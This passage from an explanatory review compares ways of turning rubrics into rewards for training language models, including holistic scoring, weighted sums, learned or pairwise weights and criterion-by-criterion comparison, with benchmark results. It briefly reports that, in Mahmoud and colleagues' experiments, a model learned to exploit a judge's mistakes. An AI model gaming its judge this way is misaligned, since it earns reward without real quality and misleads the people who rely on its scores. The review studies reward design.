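A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both columns using physicians' written criteria, so the results don't measure patients' choices or health. New weights and shorter responses barely helped. The two methods that stopped rewarding each criterion separately recovered about a third or more of the lost appropriateness and raised coverage.

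Even training on an overall score left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's, so adding up the criteria can't fully explain the drop. The missing criteria and exploitable judges that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may explain some of the rest. The effect also depended on the subject. For writing tasks, training with a weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

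Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results when the judge used the rubric to give one overall score. In one comparison on 1,000 HealthBench questions, a model trained this way scored 35.9 per cent, against 23.9 per cent for a model whose judge gave overall ratings without a rubric. When people wrote the rubrics instead of a language model, the score was about the same, at 34.8 per cent.

HealthBench scores responses against physicians' criteria, so it favours methods that use similar lists. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both as the judge in training and to grade the main results. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model later learned to exploit that judge's mistakes. These objections apply less to the results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers. On that test, training on an overall score given with a rubric did up to 7 per cent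 better, in relative terms, than training on an overall rating given without one.

### Better weights

Some researchers keep the weighted sum and try to improve the weights. Yang and colleagues have a language model compare the criteria two at a time and pick the one that matters more for the question. If it picks one, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The method then finds the weights that best fit all the comparisons, and repeats the comparisons if they are too inconsistent.

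Suppose the multiple is 3, and the model ranks giving the right capital above a heading and a friendly closing, which it ranks equally. The weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the response that says Paris now wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Better weights make it less likely that minor criteria will outvote the right answer, but it can still happen. If the rubric had four equally minor criteria, the right answer would be worth only 3/7, or 0.43, and a wrong answer that met all four would win again.

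Yang and colleagues measured how often each set of weights picked the response that six benchmarks label as preferred:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights a model assigned all at once | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
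| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

The pairwise method did best on all six benchmarks, but it beat equal weights by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers also chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated its results. The weights came from a language model's assessment of what matters in a response, and the person asking the question hadn't stated them.

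The gains carried over to training. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, won 16.7 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training, 19.1 per cent after training with equal weights and 23.5 per cent with the pairwise weights. These figures are adjusted for length, so the model couldn't improve them just by writing more.

A developer can also infer the weights from examples of better and worse responses, which makes them captured weights. Fan and colleagues trained a small network to do this on PointRubric. The learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten comparisons, by up to 5.2 percentage points, and got one fewer question right in the tenth. But the examples came from the official totals rather than people's choices, so the training could correct for how the judge scored different criteria but couldn't reveal that users cared about something the official weights undervalued.

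### Judging one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues replaced the fixed rubric with one that grows during training. For each writing prompt, a model produced several stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on a single criterion. A story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other stories it beat. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, gave it half the total weight, and split the other half equally among the older ones.

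A comparison model was trained on the whole rubric at once, with a single overall score as the reward. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its results against the original model stopped improving after a few hundred steps. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, it beat the original model 57.5 per cent of the time, while the model trained on one criterion at a time did so 73.9 per cent of the time. Human judges preferred that model's stories to the original model's 70.5 per cent of the time.

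The human result is the most useful of these because people's holistic choices played no part in the training reward. The method also improved medical answers by 25.4 per cent on the physicians' consensus criteria. The weighted sum did very badly on this kind of criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but the two experiments used different judges and rubrics, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

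Motwani and colleagues changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't show how much each change contributed. The judge compared stories instead of giving them absolute scores, it considered each criterion separately, and the target kept changing. The newest criterion got half the total weight so that the model would learn it quickly, not because anyone thought it mattered as much as all the others combined.
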